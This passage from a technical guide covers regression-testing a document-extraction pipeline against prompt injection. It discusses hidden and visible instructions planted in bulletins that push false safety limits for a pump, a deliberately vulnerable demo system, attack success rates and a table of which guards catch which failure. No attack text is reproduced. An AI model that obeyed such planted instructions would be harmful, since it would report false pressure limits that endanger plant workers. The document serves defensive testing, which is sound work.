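**Tests can become outdated.** The correct limit for P-101 changes from 80 to 110 psi on 1 April, so a test that uses the current date can pass in March and fail in April. Each test should set its own date and use a saved copy of the register. Attack files can also become too weak. If a newer model ignores the hidden line by itself, the test will pass even when the guards are broken. raginject includes a deliberately vulnerable demonstration system that follows every planted instruction. An ingestion team can keep a similar pipeline with the guards turned off and replace any attack that fails on it.

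**People tune the pipeline to known attacks.** On Guo and Wei's sanitised real web pages, fixed attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time and rewritten ones 15.8%, so a suite with only fixed attacks would have overstated the defence's effectiveness. Part of the suite should be hidden from the people who write the extraction prompt and the filters. All versions of a base document should be either hidden or visible together, because otherwise the hidden files will be near copies of the known ones.

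**The expected answer can be wrong.** In the test of a genuine building amendment, Yingyan He's automatic scoring counted 30 of 60 results as correct. A blind review raised this to 36, so the scoring had marked six good results as failures. Accepting a wrong value is more dangerous. If a test expects 100 psi for P-101 and the correct value is 80, it will accept 100 and reject 80. Two engineers should independently work out each safety limit from the approved page. A developer whose change makes a test fail shouldn't edit that test's expected answer.

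A good way to test the suite is to break the pipeline on purpose. The team can turn off the check on quoted evidence, label revision B as current or make the converter drop footers. If every test still passes after one of these changes, the suite has a gap.

### What each guard and test catches

In this table, "catches" means that a guard normally stops the failure when it works as designed. A dash means that the guard does not affect that failure. The last column shows whether the suite would reveal that the pipeline is vulnerable to the failure. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections and on the assumption that the suite contains the files described above.

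| Failure | Manifest | Conversion comparison | Content-type guard | Schema and evidence checks | Trust and merge rules | Regression suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converter drops the 80 psi footer | Misses | Catches | Misses | Partly | Misses | Catches |
| Hidden instruction in a bulletin | Partly | Catches | Misses | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Visible instruction in a bulletin | Partly | Misses | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
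| Superseded manual treated as current | Partly | Misses | Catches | Misses | Partly | Catches |
| Test value or sample setting taken as real | Partly | Misses | Catches | Partly | Partly | Catches |
| Value taken from a quoted attack | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses | Partly | Catches |
| False 120 psi where a controlled limit exists | Partly | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| False limit for a pump with no controlled value | Partly | Misses | Misses | Misses | Partly | Partly |
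| "P-101" read as "P-1O1" | Misses | Partly | Misses | Catches | Misses | Catches |
| Warning without numbers left out | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Partly |
| False text left after a withdrawal | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Partly | Catches |
| Wrong value in the approved manual | Misses | Misses | Misses | Partly | Misses | Misses |
| Hiding method that the suite doesn't contain | Partly | Partly | Misses | Partly | Partly | Misses |
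| Provider changes the model without notice | – | – | – | – | – | Partly |
| Test file has gone stale | – | – | – | – | – | Partly |
| Expected answer is wrong | – | – | – | – | – | Misses |
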